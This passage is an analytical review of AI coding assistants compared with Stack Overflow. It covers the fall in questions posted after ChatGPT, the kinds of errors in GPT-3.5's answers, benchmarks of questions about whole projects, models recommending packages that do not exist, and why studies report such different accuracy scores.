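Programmers can reduce that risk by stating which version they use and by checking the date of any page the model cites. Cornelißen recommends separately checking AI answers to questions about versions. A Stack Overflow thread has a date, and often a comment about whether the solution still works, while an answer from an AI agent may have neither.

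### The fall in new questions and answers

Both remedies, comments and searches, work only if people write publicly about new software. Da Silva and colleagues measured how much of that writing Stack Overflow lost in three five-month periods.

| | July–November 2022 | December 2022–April 2023 | December 2023–April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | 674,425 | 578,115 | 296,718 |
| Answers to them | 543,533 | 425,391 | 202,326 |
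| Comments | 1,673,906 | 1,348,982 | 718,496 |
| Questions with an answer | 63% | 57% | 56% |
| Questions with an accepted answer | 32% | 27% | 26% |

Questions fell by 56% and answers by 63% from the first period to the last. Holidays may explain part of the first drop, since the first two periods cover different months, but not the 49% fall in questions between the last two periods, which cover the same months a year apart. The first column leaves out answers posted after ChatGPT's release, so it understates how many of those questions were eventually answered.

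The number of new questions has continued to fall, from 17,915 in December 2024 to 4,166 in December 2025 and 969 in September 2026, according to Cornelißen. There were 808 in October by the 24th, a rate that would give about 1,000 for the whole month.

These monthly counts depend on when they are made, because the public database leaves out deleted questions. An early count for July 2026 was 1,442, but by late October it had fallen to 1,175. For December 2024, *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) gives 25,566 questions and Cornelißen gives 17,915, and later deletions may account for much of the difference. Questions from older months have had longer to be deleted, so the real fall since 2014 is probably steeper than the counts suggest.

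### How much of the fall ChatGPT caused

The monthly number of new questions on Stack Overflow fell much more slowly before ChatGPT's release than after it. Between the peak in March 2014 and November 2022, it fell by 47%, or about 7% a year, to 109,120. From then until September 2026, it fell by 99%, or about 71% a year, to 969. If the earlier rate had continued, there would have been about 82,000 new questions in September 2026.

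That projection is crude, because March 2014 was the site's busiest month and the decline after it may not have been steady. It also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of later AI tools or the site's own problems. Cornelißen reports that many participants in an online discussion of the figures blamed Stack Overflow's culture, such as the quick closing of questions and the harsh tone towards beginners. A shrinking site may also lose users because fewer people are left to answer questions.

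A better method is to compare Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) uses its Russian-language and Chinese-language counterparts and two sites for mathematics questions. It estimated that ChatGPT reduced posting on Stack Overflow by 15.6% relative to those sites, and two related estimates were smaller, at about 11% and 14%. A later version of the study, by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, put the fall at 25%, according to *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026).

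These estimates are much smaller than 99% because they cover only the first months after the release. They are good evidence that ChatGPT reduced posting early on, but they don't measure its effect since then.

The Reddit study shows that a site could avoid such losses. It covered communities where people ask for information that a model could give them, and its results rule out a fall of more than 3.4% in posts there after ChatGPT's release. Events specific to Reddit, such as the 2023 protests and a licensing deal with Google, make its later figures harder to interpret. But if people kept asking similar questions on Reddit, ChatGPT's existence alone can't explain why Stack Overflow lost so many questions.

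*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* says AI accelerated the decline but was not its only cause, which fits this evidence. However, it wrongly cites Stack Overflow's layoff of 28% of its staff as one sign of trouble before AI. The company announced the layoffs in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release.

### What people still ask

Simple questions have become much less common on Stack Overflow. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 Python questions. On average, 33% were basic before ChatGPT's release, compared with about 7% three years after it. Over the same five years, the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The code in the questions also became more complex, which supports the finding because that measure did not rely on the model's ratings.

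The decline in basic questions was concentrated in subjects that already had a lot of material on Stack Overflow, where models have the most to learn from. These subjects also fell as a share of all questions, while less common ones gained. Han and colleagues found that topics had not shifted in the same way between 2019 and 2022, so the change is probably not just the continuation of an old trend. The tag for OpenAI's API, which was too new for early models to have much training data on it, grew from 0.008% to 0.15% of questions.

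Stack Overflow has lost most of its advanced questions, but they make up a larger share of the total because easy questions have declined faster. If the Python percentages held for the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025.

*Stack Overflow is not dead yet* also finds that questions became longer and harder after ChatGPT's release, and that answers became longer. Knowledge at Wharton reports similar research by Neha Sharma, in which routine coding questions appear to have moved to AI tools while more novel problems still needed human expertise.

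### Quality and the departure of experts

There is little sign that the remaining posts got worse, at least early on. INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing* reports that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant drop in quality, as measured by users' feedback, although people at every level of experience were posting less. But votes are a weak guide to correctness, and average feedback leaves out the good answers that people might otherwise have written.

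Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that users with high reputations were leaving at an accelerating rate. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that newer users tended to leave first and that the experts' departure rate was catching up with theirs. It presents this as a disproportionate loss of the most skilled people, which is more dramatic than the details it reports. Ching argues that experts lose interest when AI produces answers that look as good as their own.

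That explanation is plausible, but the timing may not fit. Experts began leaving faster in 2022, according to Infrastructure News' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar*, and ChatGPT came out on November 30 of that year. If the change began in the spring or summer, something else must have started it. The loss of experts still matters for keeping answers current, because a new problem with a new library may need someone with long experience to solve it.

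### The company's reply

Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told ITPro that "Stack is far from dead." In an October 2026 statement, which Slashdot reprinted, the company argued that developers were reaching its knowledge in a different way and that people were mistaking this for the knowledge disappearing. It said that 64% of respondents to its 2026 survey visited less often for simple questions, but that developers also reported asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI answers. It added that the public site was only one part of its business.

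In its statement, the company does not dispute that the number of questions has fallen. Its claim about advanced questions fits Han and colleagues' finding only if it refers to their share of all questions, because the number of advanced questions has almost certainly fallen too. The company is right that its archive remains useful, especially for software that has hardly changed. But people can use the archive to check an AI answer only if it covers their version of the software, and the archive now grows very slowly.

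AI developers face the same shortage of new questions and answers when they train models. Documentation and published code can replace some of this material, but they describe how a library is supposed to work and are less likely to record the odd failures that used to send people to Stack Overflow. Cornelißen notes that it is still unclear whether they will be enough.

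## Which questions get wrong answers

Kabir and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's most common kind of error was misunderstanding the question, which newer training data would not necessarily prevent. Outdated information explains only some of its wrong answers.

### Four kinds of error

| Kind of error | Share of wrong answers | Share of all answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual: the reply misunderstands the question | 54% | about 28% | A user asked how to use public and private access modifiers, and GPT-3.5 gave the benefits of encapsulation |
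| Factual: a statement is false | 36% | about 19% | A link to a page that doesn't exist |
| Code: the code fails or gives the wrong result | 28% | about 15% | A loop that runs only while a number is both below 0 and above 10 |
| Terminology: a term is wrong | 12% | about 6% | Python code with the label "perl" |

(Access modifiers are keywords that control which parts of a program can use a piece of code. Encapsulation is the principle behind them.)

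Kabir and colleagues don't say what total their percentages are based on. The 54% can't be a share of all answers, because only 52% of all answers contained any error. The percentages add up to more than 100% because some answers had several kinds of error.

In one case, a user complained that the file upload area of a website wasn't working, and included the page's HTML and JavaScript. The user meant the part of the page where visitors choose a file, but GPT-3.5 replied as if the question were about the act of uploading. It explained how to set the file's path, find the file on the computer and deal with browser restrictions on requests to other sites. The human answer was to give the file field in the HTML a suitable `id`, the label that a script typically uses to find an element on a page.

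GPT-3.5's advice here could have been accurate but useless. A reader who checked each statement against the documentation might have found nothing wrong, because the mistake is only visible when the reply is compared with the question. For a similar reason, Kabir and colleagues argue that methods for reducing invented facts would do little to prevent conceptual errors.

Most of the code errors would not stop a program from starting. Wrong logic made up 48% of them, wrong use of a library or function 39%, incomplete code 11% and wrong syntax 2%. These percentages come from roughly 75 answers, so the 2% represents very few cases.

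A C++ question shows how wrong logic can make things worse. The user's program had a list with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9. It asked for a position and a value, stored the value, and was supposed to stop if the position didn't exist. Instead, it crashed. The check before storing was:

`if(i>=0||i<10)`

The symbol `||` means "or", and every number is at least 0 or below 10, so the program tried to store values at positions that didn't exist. Replacing `||` with `&&`, which means "and", fixes this.

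GPT-3.5 placed the error in a different line, which correctly ended the program when the position was below 0 or above 9. It changed the "or" in that line to "and". The new condition was impossible, as stated in the reply, because no number is both below 0 and above 9. The program would still have stored values in the wrong place, and it would also have had no way to stop.

### Types of question and popular questions

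Kabir and colleagues had balanced their sample by type and popularity, which allows a comparison of the error rates.

| Questions | Answers with an error | Incomplete | Wordy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 55% | 37% | 60% |
| How-to | 53% | 33% | 87% |
| Conceptual | 52% | 36% | 84% |
| Most viewed | 45% | 36% | 84% |
| Middle of the ranking | 54% | 36% | 74% |
| Least viewed | 58% | 34% | 72% |

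The error rates for the three question types are not significantly different, but with about 170 questions of each type, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The true error rate for debugging questions could be anywhere from about 7 percentage points lower to about 13 points higher than for conceptual questions.

Other studies don't settle which type is hardest. Liu and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT helped students less with debugging, but they had very little data. *What Characteristics Make ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?* (2025) examined ChatGPT conversations that developers had linked in GitHub discussions of software problems. ChatGPT was most helpful for writing code, recommending tools and fixing bugs, and less helpful for explaining code or providing general information. Even for writing code, only 123 of 196 conversations were helpful. Developers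 could reply when a fix failed, so these conversations may make ChatGPT look better at debugging than single answers would.

Popularity had a clearer effect. GPT-3.5 made errors in 45% of its answers to the most viewed questions and 58% of those to the least viewed. The difference is barely statistically significant, and the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 23 percentage points.

Kabir and colleagues suggest that the model had seen more about popular topics during training. That is plausible, but a question's view count reflects interest in it rather than how much people have written about its subject. A question with 42 views may be about a common programming language and still be hard because it is badly worded or depends on one person's code. Popular questions are more likely to be short and general, such as how to check whether a variable exists in JavaScript.

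Memorised answers are a less likely explanation, because they should have made GPT-3.5 match the accepted answer more often on the most viewed questions. Its answers fully matched the accepted one for 21% of the most viewed questions and 25% of the least viewed. The error rate on the most viewed questions was still 45%, so users in 2023 had little reason to trust an answer just because its subject was popular.

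### Frameworks and libraries

Da Silva and colleagues looked at subjects more directly. They took the quarter of questions on which each model's answer was least similar to the accepted one, and the quarter on which it was most similar, and sorted both by subject. Two subjects dominated: programming languages themselves, and frameworks and libraries. (A framework is ready-made code that also sets the overall structure of a program, such as a website.)

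| Subject | Share of GPT-3.5's least similar answers | Share of GPT-3.5's most similar answers |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and libraries | 39.6% | 23.7% |
| Programming languages | 20.8% | 40.5% |

LLaMA-2-7b's results were almost the same. The two groups are about equal in size, so roughly 63% of their framework and library questions were in the low group, compared with 34% of their programming language questions.

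A correct answer can have low similarity to the human answer, as GPT-3.5's answer about Power BI did. Kabir and colleagues noticed that almost half of the correct answers to debugging questions used different logic or a different library from the human answer. Frameworks also often allow several solutions, so correct answers about them may score lower. The two models had 64% of their low-scoring questions in common. Da Silva and colleagues take this as a sign that the models share limitations, but both were measured against the same accepted answers, and an unusual accepted answer would lower both scores.

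Some of the low scores reflected real failures. One user could not log in to an application with valid details because the program had stored the password without hashing it. GPT-3.5 advised the user to check the login details and the way the program created users, but missed the cause. Da Silva and colleagues found that the models did well on popular, standard features of a library and badly on rarely used features and unwritten conventions.

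Another user's app kept people logged in after they clicked "Logout". The web page ran at `localhost` and its server at `127.0.0.1`. Both names normally refer to the user's own computer, but browsers treat them as different sites, so the browser had not handled the session cookies properly. The models gave general advice about the setup and the sign-out options. Neither model could open the question's link to some of the code. GPT-3.5's low group contained 10 framework and library questions with external links, and its high group contained 2.

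Questions that included error messages or expected results as well as code also tended to score higher. Of GPT-3.5's low-scoring questions about frameworks and libraries, 79% had only code as supporting material, compared with about 60% of the high-scoring ones. Including error messages or expected results may help, though the researchers did not test whether adding an error message to the same question improves the answer. Questions with more tags tended to score lower, but the correlation (−0.11) is too weak to matter.

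Da Silva and colleagues then examined questions from users who said they had already tried ChatGPT. Frameworks and libraries were the subject of 41% of the questions from established users and 38% of those from new users. The researchers see this as confirmation that these subjects are hard for ChatGPT. But it is only slight evidence that ChatGPT is especially weak on them, because they made up about 32% of the high and low groups combined, and the samples of 91 and 86 questions have a margin of error of about ten points.

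Taken together, the evidence suggests that GPT-3.5 did worse on frameworks and libraries than on languages, but doesn't show how much worse.

### Questions about a whole project

Many of these errors have probably become rarer. Kabir and colleagues took 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly and gave them to GPT-4, which got 6 right. They left out the questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly, so this check could only reveal improvements. The steep rise in StackEval scores by late 2024 is better evidence of progress.

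Questions that depend on a particular project are still difficult. *SWE-QA* has 720 such questions about 15 Python projects, most of them well known. Models wrote the questions from templates based on real GitHub discussions, and experienced developers revised the answers. A typical question involves about nine functions in three files.

*SWE-QA-Pro* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used 260 questions about 26 less-known Python projects. It excluded questions that strong models could answer well without seeing the code.

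In both tests, each model answered once from memory and once as an agent that could search the project's files. A model judge scored the answers for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning. The scores below are out of 100; Lyu and colleagues' 50-point totals and both tests' correctness scores were converted to that scale.

| Test | Model | Total, from memory | Total, as an agent | Correctness, from memory | Correctness, as an agent |
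|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-QA* | GPT-5.1 | 61 | 71 | 48 | 61 |
| *SWE-QA* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 66 | 39 | 54 |
| *SWE-QA-Pro* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55 | 81 | 33 | 73 |
| *SWE-QA-Pro* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51 | 79 | 25 | 71 |
| *SWE-QA-Pro* | GPT-4o | 53 | 66 | 31 | 56 |
| *SWE-QA-Pro* | Llama 3.3 70B | 49 | 47 | 23 | 28 |

These models all date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. The two tests used different instructions for the judge, so their scores can't be compared.

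The total scores make the answers from memory look better than they were. Without seeing the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87 for relevance and 81 for clarity, but only 33 for correctness. It evidently understood what the questions were about, but its answers were mostly wrong. GPT-3.5, by contrast, misread the question about file uploads. Such misreadings may have become less common, but models still give wrong answers when they lack information about the asker's code.

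Access to the files helped a great deal, but the gains in *SWE-QA-Pro* are partly due to its design. Lyu and colleagues chose questions that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered badly from memory, so those models had more room to improve. On *SWE-QA*, which had no such filter, GPT-5.1's correctness rose by 13 points. Llama 3.3 barely improved, which suggests that a model also has to be good at using the tools.

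The hardest types of question differed between the two tests. On *SWE-QA*, agents scored highest on questions about why developers had designed something a certain way (71 on average) and lowest on questions about a project's overall structure (62). On *SWE-QA-Pro*, questions about the reasons for a design were among the hardest, and questions about where to find a particular piece of code were among the easiest. One possible reason is that people have written a lot about the design of well-known projects, and models learned some of it in training. For an obscure project, a model has to infer the reasons from the code.

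*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers changed the names, file layout and other familiar features of well-known projects without changing what the programs did. Every model they tested performed worse on the altered projects and needed more work to navigate the code. An agent's results on a famous open-source project may therefore overstate how well it would handle a company's private code.

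### Project questions from Stack Overflow

Unlike those two tests, *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) used questions that programmers wrote themselves, taken from Stack Overflow and concerning 49 open-source Java projects. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, answered 482 questions, and the same two models scored the answers from 1 to 10.

Both models did worse on questions from after their training cutoffs. Claude's average fell from 6.6 to 5.4 and GPT-4o's from 7.0 to 6.0. Some answers to the older questions repeated the accepted answer almost word for word, so memorization probably accounts for part of the difference.

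The models tended to score well on questions about how to use a library's functions or what a concept means. They had more trouble with configuration and with making two tools work together. For example, they did well on a question about the functions of Lucene, a search library, but badly on one about configuring Solr, a search server built on Lucene. This pattern is only an impression, because Alebachew and colleagues did not classify the questions formally. But Lyu and colleagues also found that configuration was difficult, because its effects are often spread over several files and appear only when the program runs.

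A project's popularity made little difference, which seems to conflict with Kabir and colleagues' result for popular questions. However, even the least popular project in the full collection had 958 stars on GitHub (stars are roughly like bookmarks), so the study provides little evidence about obscure software.

Search tools had mixed effects. Alebachew and colleagues conclude that access to the project's code improves answers, and Claude's average score on questions about the projects rose from 6.5 to 7.0. But in their own table, GPT-4o's average fell from 6.9 to about 5.2. Irrelevant files can distract a model, and GPT-4o seems to have been worse at using the search results.

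### Invented packages

Models also sometimes recommend libraries that don't exist. Programmers usually install libraries as packages from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, so an attacker can register the invented name and upload malicious code. Anyone who later follows the model's advice will install that code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five models in April 2026 and checked the names against the registries.

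| Model | Invented share of package mentions |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% |

In a study of models from 2023 and 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The open model in Churilov's test, DeepSeek V3.2, did far better than the older average for open models. Commercial models have not clearly improved. Churilov's final figures leave out some false alarms, such as correct code in which a package goes by a different name. Before those corrections, the rates were 4.6% to 6.1%, about the same as the older 5.2%.

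The rates were lower for real Stack Overflow questions. In answers to two sets of them, 2.3% and 3.1% of package mentions were invented, compared with 4.8% and 5.4% for two sets of questions written by a model. The models may have seen the Stack Overflow questions in training, so the rate could be higher for new questions.

Small models that people run on their own computers may still do worse. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that a checking program flagged 179 of 823 package names from such models (21.7%). But only about half of the flagged names were missing from PyPI, so about 11% of all the names were for nonexistent packages. Many of the others were real packages with misleading names, most commonly `pil`, which a programmer might install when looking for the image library Pillow.

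An invented package is usually harmless because the installation fails. Attackers have rarely exploited the names so far. Of 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, 25 were registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

Churilov did not test agents that can look up packages. An agent that searches the registry first would avoid most nonexistent names, but finding a package doesn't show that it is safe, because an attacker may have already registered the name.

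### Questions with missing details

Some questions lack information that searching can't supply. Suppose someone asks for a program that removes duplicate customers from a list, and two entries have the same email address but different names. Whether the program should delete one of them depends on what the user means by "duplicate", and the answer may not be in the code or the documentation.

Stack Overflow readers often use a comment to ask what the user meant. Kabir and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on a single reply to each question, so their test had no such exchange. Some of GPT-3.5's conceptual errors might not have occurred if the test had included a clarifying question and the user's answer.

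Missing information remains a problem for newer systems. *Asking What Matters* (2026) cites recent studies that identify it as one of the main reasons agents fail, and uses 700 incomplete programming tasks to examine which details matter most for success. Asking more questions is not always better, because it takes up the user's time and can bring in irrelevant information. According to research on the ClarifyGPT system, described in *Curiosity by Design* (2025), just telling a model to ask when it is uncertain can help.

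*CONTRA* (2026) uses a more selective method. A model produces many possible questions, and the system keeps those that are relevant and whose answers would change what the program does. After each reply, the system decides whether to ask another question. In the example above, it should ask whether a shared email address makes two customers duplicates, but not what the company sells.

Even a well-chosen question helps only if the user can answer it. *Asking What Matters* used a simulated user, but a real one may not know which version of a library is installed, or may not realise that `localhost` and `127.0.0.1` count as different sites.

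### Where people also struggle

The questions that models get wrong may be hard for people too. Even just before ChatGPT's release, most of the recent questions on Stack Overflow had no accepted answer. GPT-3.5 did worst on the least viewed questions, but we don't know how often people fail on similar questions, because Kabir and colleagues compared its answers only with accepted answers.

Project-specific questions are also hard for strangers on Stack Overflow, who usually see only the code the asker has posted. A colleague who knows the project would be a better human comparison, but neither *SWE-QA* nor *SWE-QA-Pro* measured how well such a person does in the same time. Configuration questions are also difficult for both sources. Alebachew and colleagues cite earlier research showing that human answers about configuration are especially likely to go out of date.

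People sometimes correctly answer questions that ChatGPT got wrong. Da Silva and colleagues describe a user who posted ChatGPT's code for adding time zones to dates. The person who answered suggested a different library and warned that the one ChatGPT had used was deprecated. Another user had asked ChatGPT for a query to a map database. The person who answered pointed out that the query's syntax was invalid and wrote a better one.

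These examples can't show how often people correctly answer questions that ChatGPT gets wrong. They also overrepresent ChatGPT's failures, because anyone who got a good answer from it had no reason to post. The questions in UQ have the opposite bias, because they are ones that people left unanswered. A fair comparison would need a random sample of new programming questions, including those that nobody on Stack Overflow answers.

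## Why the measurements disagree

The researchers who tested GPT-3.5 chose their own questions and rules for a correct answer, and their scores for the model range from 19% to 94%. No published comparison appears to have used a random sample of new questions that included unanswered ones.

Kabir, Hassan and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance*, reported the highest score. (The lead author is not the Kabir whose team graded 517 answers.) They started with 130 Stack Overflow threads that Java programmers had linked to in their GitHub code. For 32 of these questions, 30 developers judged GPT-3.5's answer and the human one without knowing which was which. A majority judged 30 of GPT-3.5's answers correct, compared with 25 of the human ones.

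### The scores side by side

| Study | Questions | What graders compared the answer with | What counts as success | GPT-3.5 | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir, Hassan and colleagues | 32 on Java | Their own judgement | At least half the raters call it correct | 94% | 78% |
| Xu and colleagues | 40 on Java and Python | Their own judgement | The rater notices no factual error | 73% | 98% |
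| Hasan and colleagues | 200 on JavaScript and Python | Accepted or upvoted answers, running code, documentation | Any one of these supports it | 73%* | – |
| Chen, Arunasalam and Celik | 122 security misconceptions | The known facts | The reply rejects the false claim | 70.5% | – |
| Li and colleagues (InfiBench) | 234 reworded questions | Keywords, tests, templates | Share of marks, best of ten replies | 56.5% | 65% |
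| Delile and colleagues | 82 on privacy | The Stack Overflow answer | Two of three annotators say the answers agree | 56% | – |
| Shah and colleagues (StackEval) | 925 from 2018–2023 | The accepted answer | A model judge finds it usable | 54% | – |
| Xu and colleagues | The same 40 | Their own judgement | It fully addresses the question | 52% | 84% |
| Kabir and colleagues | 517, balanced by type, age and popularity | Accepted answer, documentation, other sources | It contains no error of any kind | 48% | – |
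| Shah and colleagues (StackUnseen) | 194 from 2024 | The accepted answer | A model judge finds it usable | 22% | – |
| Hamer and colleagues | 108 Java security samples | CodeQL's list of faults | The scanner finds no vulnerability | 19% | 23% |

(*This score belongs to text-davinci-003, a different OpenAI model. A dash means that the researchers did not grade human answers by the same rule.)

Five of the scores lie between 48% and 57%, but each uses a different definition of success, so their closeness doesn't show that the studies agree. The smaller studies' figures could also be far off by chance. Xu and colleagues' 52%, for example, comes from about 66 assessments, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 64%.

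The table leaves out Liu and colleagues' experiment with 44 students because its scores measure the programs that students wrote with ChatGPT's help. *Which is a better programming assistant?* (2023) reports average scores on algorithm tasks of 38.7 with ChatGPT and 5.0 with Stack Overflow. Liu and colleagues' task results give exactly the same averages, so the two papers evidently describe the same students. Counting them as separate studies would overstate the amount of evidence.

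### How much error a grader allows

Kabir and colleagues count an answer as incorrect if it contains any error. If each sentence in a 14-sentence answer has an independent 95% chance of being right, 49% of such answers would pass (0.95¹⁴ = 0.49).

If each answer had 14 sentences and each sentence had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a grader who allowed no errors would pass 49% of answers, while one who allowed a single wrong sentence would pass 85% (0.95¹⁴ + 14 × 0.05 × 0.95¹³ = 0.85). Real errors tend to cluster in certain answers, which would make this gap smaller. Even so, the difference in grading rules could explain much of the gap between the 48% found under strict grading and the 73% that Hasan and colleagues found.

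With seven sentences instead of 14, 70% of answers would pass the strict rule.

A test by Kabir, Hassan and colleagues shows how much the rule for judging an answer matters. They asked GPT-3.5 to change 48 existing Java files, each time adding something that the project's developers had once added with the help of a Stack Overflow thread. For 13 of the files, the researchers could compile the whole project. GPT-3.5's version compiled in 11 of these 13 cases (85%) but matched the logic of the developers' code in only 5 (38%). Some of the other versions worked but handled fewer unusual inputs, and one left out parts of the file that it was supposed to keep.

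GPT-3.5 succeeded in 22 of the 48 files (46%), so the team that reported the highest score for its answers also found that it failed more than half the time when its code had to fit into a real project.

### Who does the grading

GPT-3.5 scored higher than the human answers in the 32-question test because the developers disagreed or were unsure about some of the human answers. Most of the developers rated one GPT-3.5 answer incorrect and none of the human answers incorrect. But most were unsure about three human answers, and four others got no majority for any rating, so none of those seven counted as correct.

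| Individual ratings | Correct | Unsure | Incorrect | Correct, as a share of firm verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 231 | 40 | 29 | 89% |
| Human answers | 206 | 69 | 25 | 89% |

When developers decided whether an answer was correct, they judged the same share correct for GPT-3.5 and Stack Overflow. The study is therefore good evidence that they felt surer about GPT-3.5's answers, but weak evidence that those answers were correct more often.

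Twenty of the 30 raters also had only one or two years' experience with Java, and none had more than ten. The researchers divided them into six groups of five, and in the most experienced group, four people had at least three years' experience. Only this group called the human answers correct more often than GPT-3.5's. It also called 22% of GPT-3.5's answers incorrect, compared with 7% in the other five groups. One would expect this pattern if less experienced programmers miss more errors, but the groups had partly different questions, so this group may have seen worse answers.

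Preferences differed even more between studies. These 30 developers preferred GPT-3.5's answer in 68% of comparisons, while the twelve participants in Kabir and colleagues' experiment did so in 35%. Among the 30 developers, preference correlated strongly with how readable (0.70) and informative (0.73) they found an answer, but only weakly with whether they thought GPT-3.5's answer was correct (0.26).

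For 97 of the 130 questions, the researchers themselves preferred GPT-3.5's answer, again mostly for its clarity and coverage. They considered none of the answers from either source "fundamentally wrong". For a question about reading and writing the Windows registry from Java, they chose GPT-3.5's two short examples over a human answer with 386 lines of code. But GPT-3.5's examples need an extra library, so a programmer who can't add one would probably have chosen the human answer, which doesn't need it.

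Xu and colleagues' raters left 14 of 80 assessments blank, which could have distorted the scores if those questions were harder. GPT-3.5 would have fully addressed the question in about 43% of cases if it had failed every skipped assessment, and in 60% if it had passed them all. For the human answers, the same limits are about 69% and 86%. The ranges don't overlap, so the missing ratings cannot explain why people did better in that study.

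### Which questions go into the sample

GPT-3.5's error rate in Kabir and colleagues' sample rose from 45% for the most viewed questions to 54% for the middle group and 58% for the least viewed. If 80% of a sample came from the most viewed group and 10% from each of the others, the overall error rate would be about 47% instead of 52%:

0.8 × 45% + 0.1 × 54% + 0.1 × 58% = 47.2%

The right weights depend on whose experience the error rate should describe. A sample weighted by page views would consist almost entirely of popular questions and have an error rate of about 45%. That figure suits someone with a common problem who would otherwise search Stack Overflow, but not someone about to post a new question.

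Any mix of these three groups would have an error rate between 45% and 58%, so popularity explains only a small part of the spread. Other differences between samples can matter much more. For example, GPT-3.5 scored 54% on StackEval but 22% on the newer questions of StackUnseen, under the same grading method.

The 130 Java threads are nearly the opposite of StackUnseen. Programmers had found them useful enough to cite, and 102 are requests for code to do a defined task, such as joining two arrays. Only four are about debugging, compared with a third of Kabir and colleagues' sample. GPT-3.5's training data probably included many solutions to these tasks. This and the lenient grading may be the main reasons for the 94%.

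### What GPT-4's six corrections show

GPT-4's results also depend on which questions are chosen. Kabir and colleagues tested it on 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly. GPT-4 got 6 right, and they concluded that its rate of inaccuracy was "still high".

The test contained only questions that GPT-3.5 had failed, so the other 15 don't show a general error rate of 71%. By the same method, GPT-3.5's error rate would be 100%.

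A rough overall figure for GPT-4 has to include the 48% of questions that GPT-3.5 got right. If GPT-4 also answered all of those correctly and fixed 6/21 of the rest, its score would be:

48% + 52% × 6/21 = 63%

This estimate assumes that GPT-4 correctly answered every question that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly, so it is the highest score possible at that rate of correction. If GPT-4 had failed on a tenth of those questions, its score would have been about 58%.

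The correction rate is very uncertain because it comes from only 21 questions. GPT-4 could correct anywhere from about 14% to 50% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers, which would put GPT-4's best-case score between 55% and 74%. On StackEval, GPT-4 scored 74% and GPT-3.5 scored 54%, a net gain equal to 43% of GPT-3.5's failures. That is within the range, so the two results are compatible even though they seem very different.

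The recheck doesn't prove that GPT-4 was better. ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts, so GPT-3.5 would probably have got some of the 21 questions right on a second try. To separate luck from improvement, the researchers would have needed to ask both models all the questions again, including those GPT-3.5 had answered correctly.

### How good the accepted answers are

Several of the scores depend on the accepted answer being right. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, evaluators chose the accepted answer 66% of the time, which is a partial check on that assumption. Each question had only two answers, so random choices would have matched half the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement is fairly low, with a kappa of about 0.32.

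The evaluators may have been at fault as often as the askers. They worked in information technology and were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. About ten people judged each question, and they also agreed little with one another (an alpha of 0.30).

Suppose one answer in each pair was better, and the askers and the evaluators were equally good at identifying it and made their mistakes independently. To agree 66% of the time, each group would have to be right about 78% of the time (0.78² + 0.22² ≈ 0.66). But they would also agree 66% of the time if the askers were always right and the evaluators were right 66% of the time, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show how accurate each group was.

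Askers may also accept answers for reasons other than correctness. In a larger set of 24,496 questions from the same study, the accepted answer was the longest one 63% of the time. There were about 2.2 answers per question, so choosing at random would pick the longest a little under 50% of the time. A longer answer may well be more helpful, so this is only slight evidence of bias.

Scores can depend on what counts as success. In Delile and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5 scores 56% if only agreement with the Stack Overflow answer counts, but 71% if cases in which annotators found GPT-3.5's answer more accurate count too.

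### Human answers that a model may have written

AI-written posts among the human answers would usually make people and models look more alike than they are. If people fully address 84% of questions and a model 52%, as in Xu and colleagues' sample, and one in ten "human" answers came from the model, the measured human score would fall to about 81% and the gap would shrink from 32 percentage points to 29.

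This is a minor problem for most of the early comparisons. Xu and colleagues and Hasan and colleagues used questions from 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until November 30 of that year. The problem is greater for anyone who wants to test current models on current questions.

Researchers could try to screen out answers written by ChatGPT with SOGPTSpotter, a detector that Ma and colleagues built for Stack Overflow. It has ChatGPT write a sample answer to the same question and flags a post if it resembles the sample closely enough. In a test on 600 human and 600 ChatGPT answers, it classified 97.7% correctly. Based on the published percentages, it caught 580 of the ChatGPT answers and wrongly flagged 8 of the human ones (1.3%).

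The detector did worse on short answers and on answers that were mostly code, both of which are common on Stack Overflow. It was also less accurate on text by other models such as Claude 3. The researchers didn't test it on answers that a person had partly rewritten.

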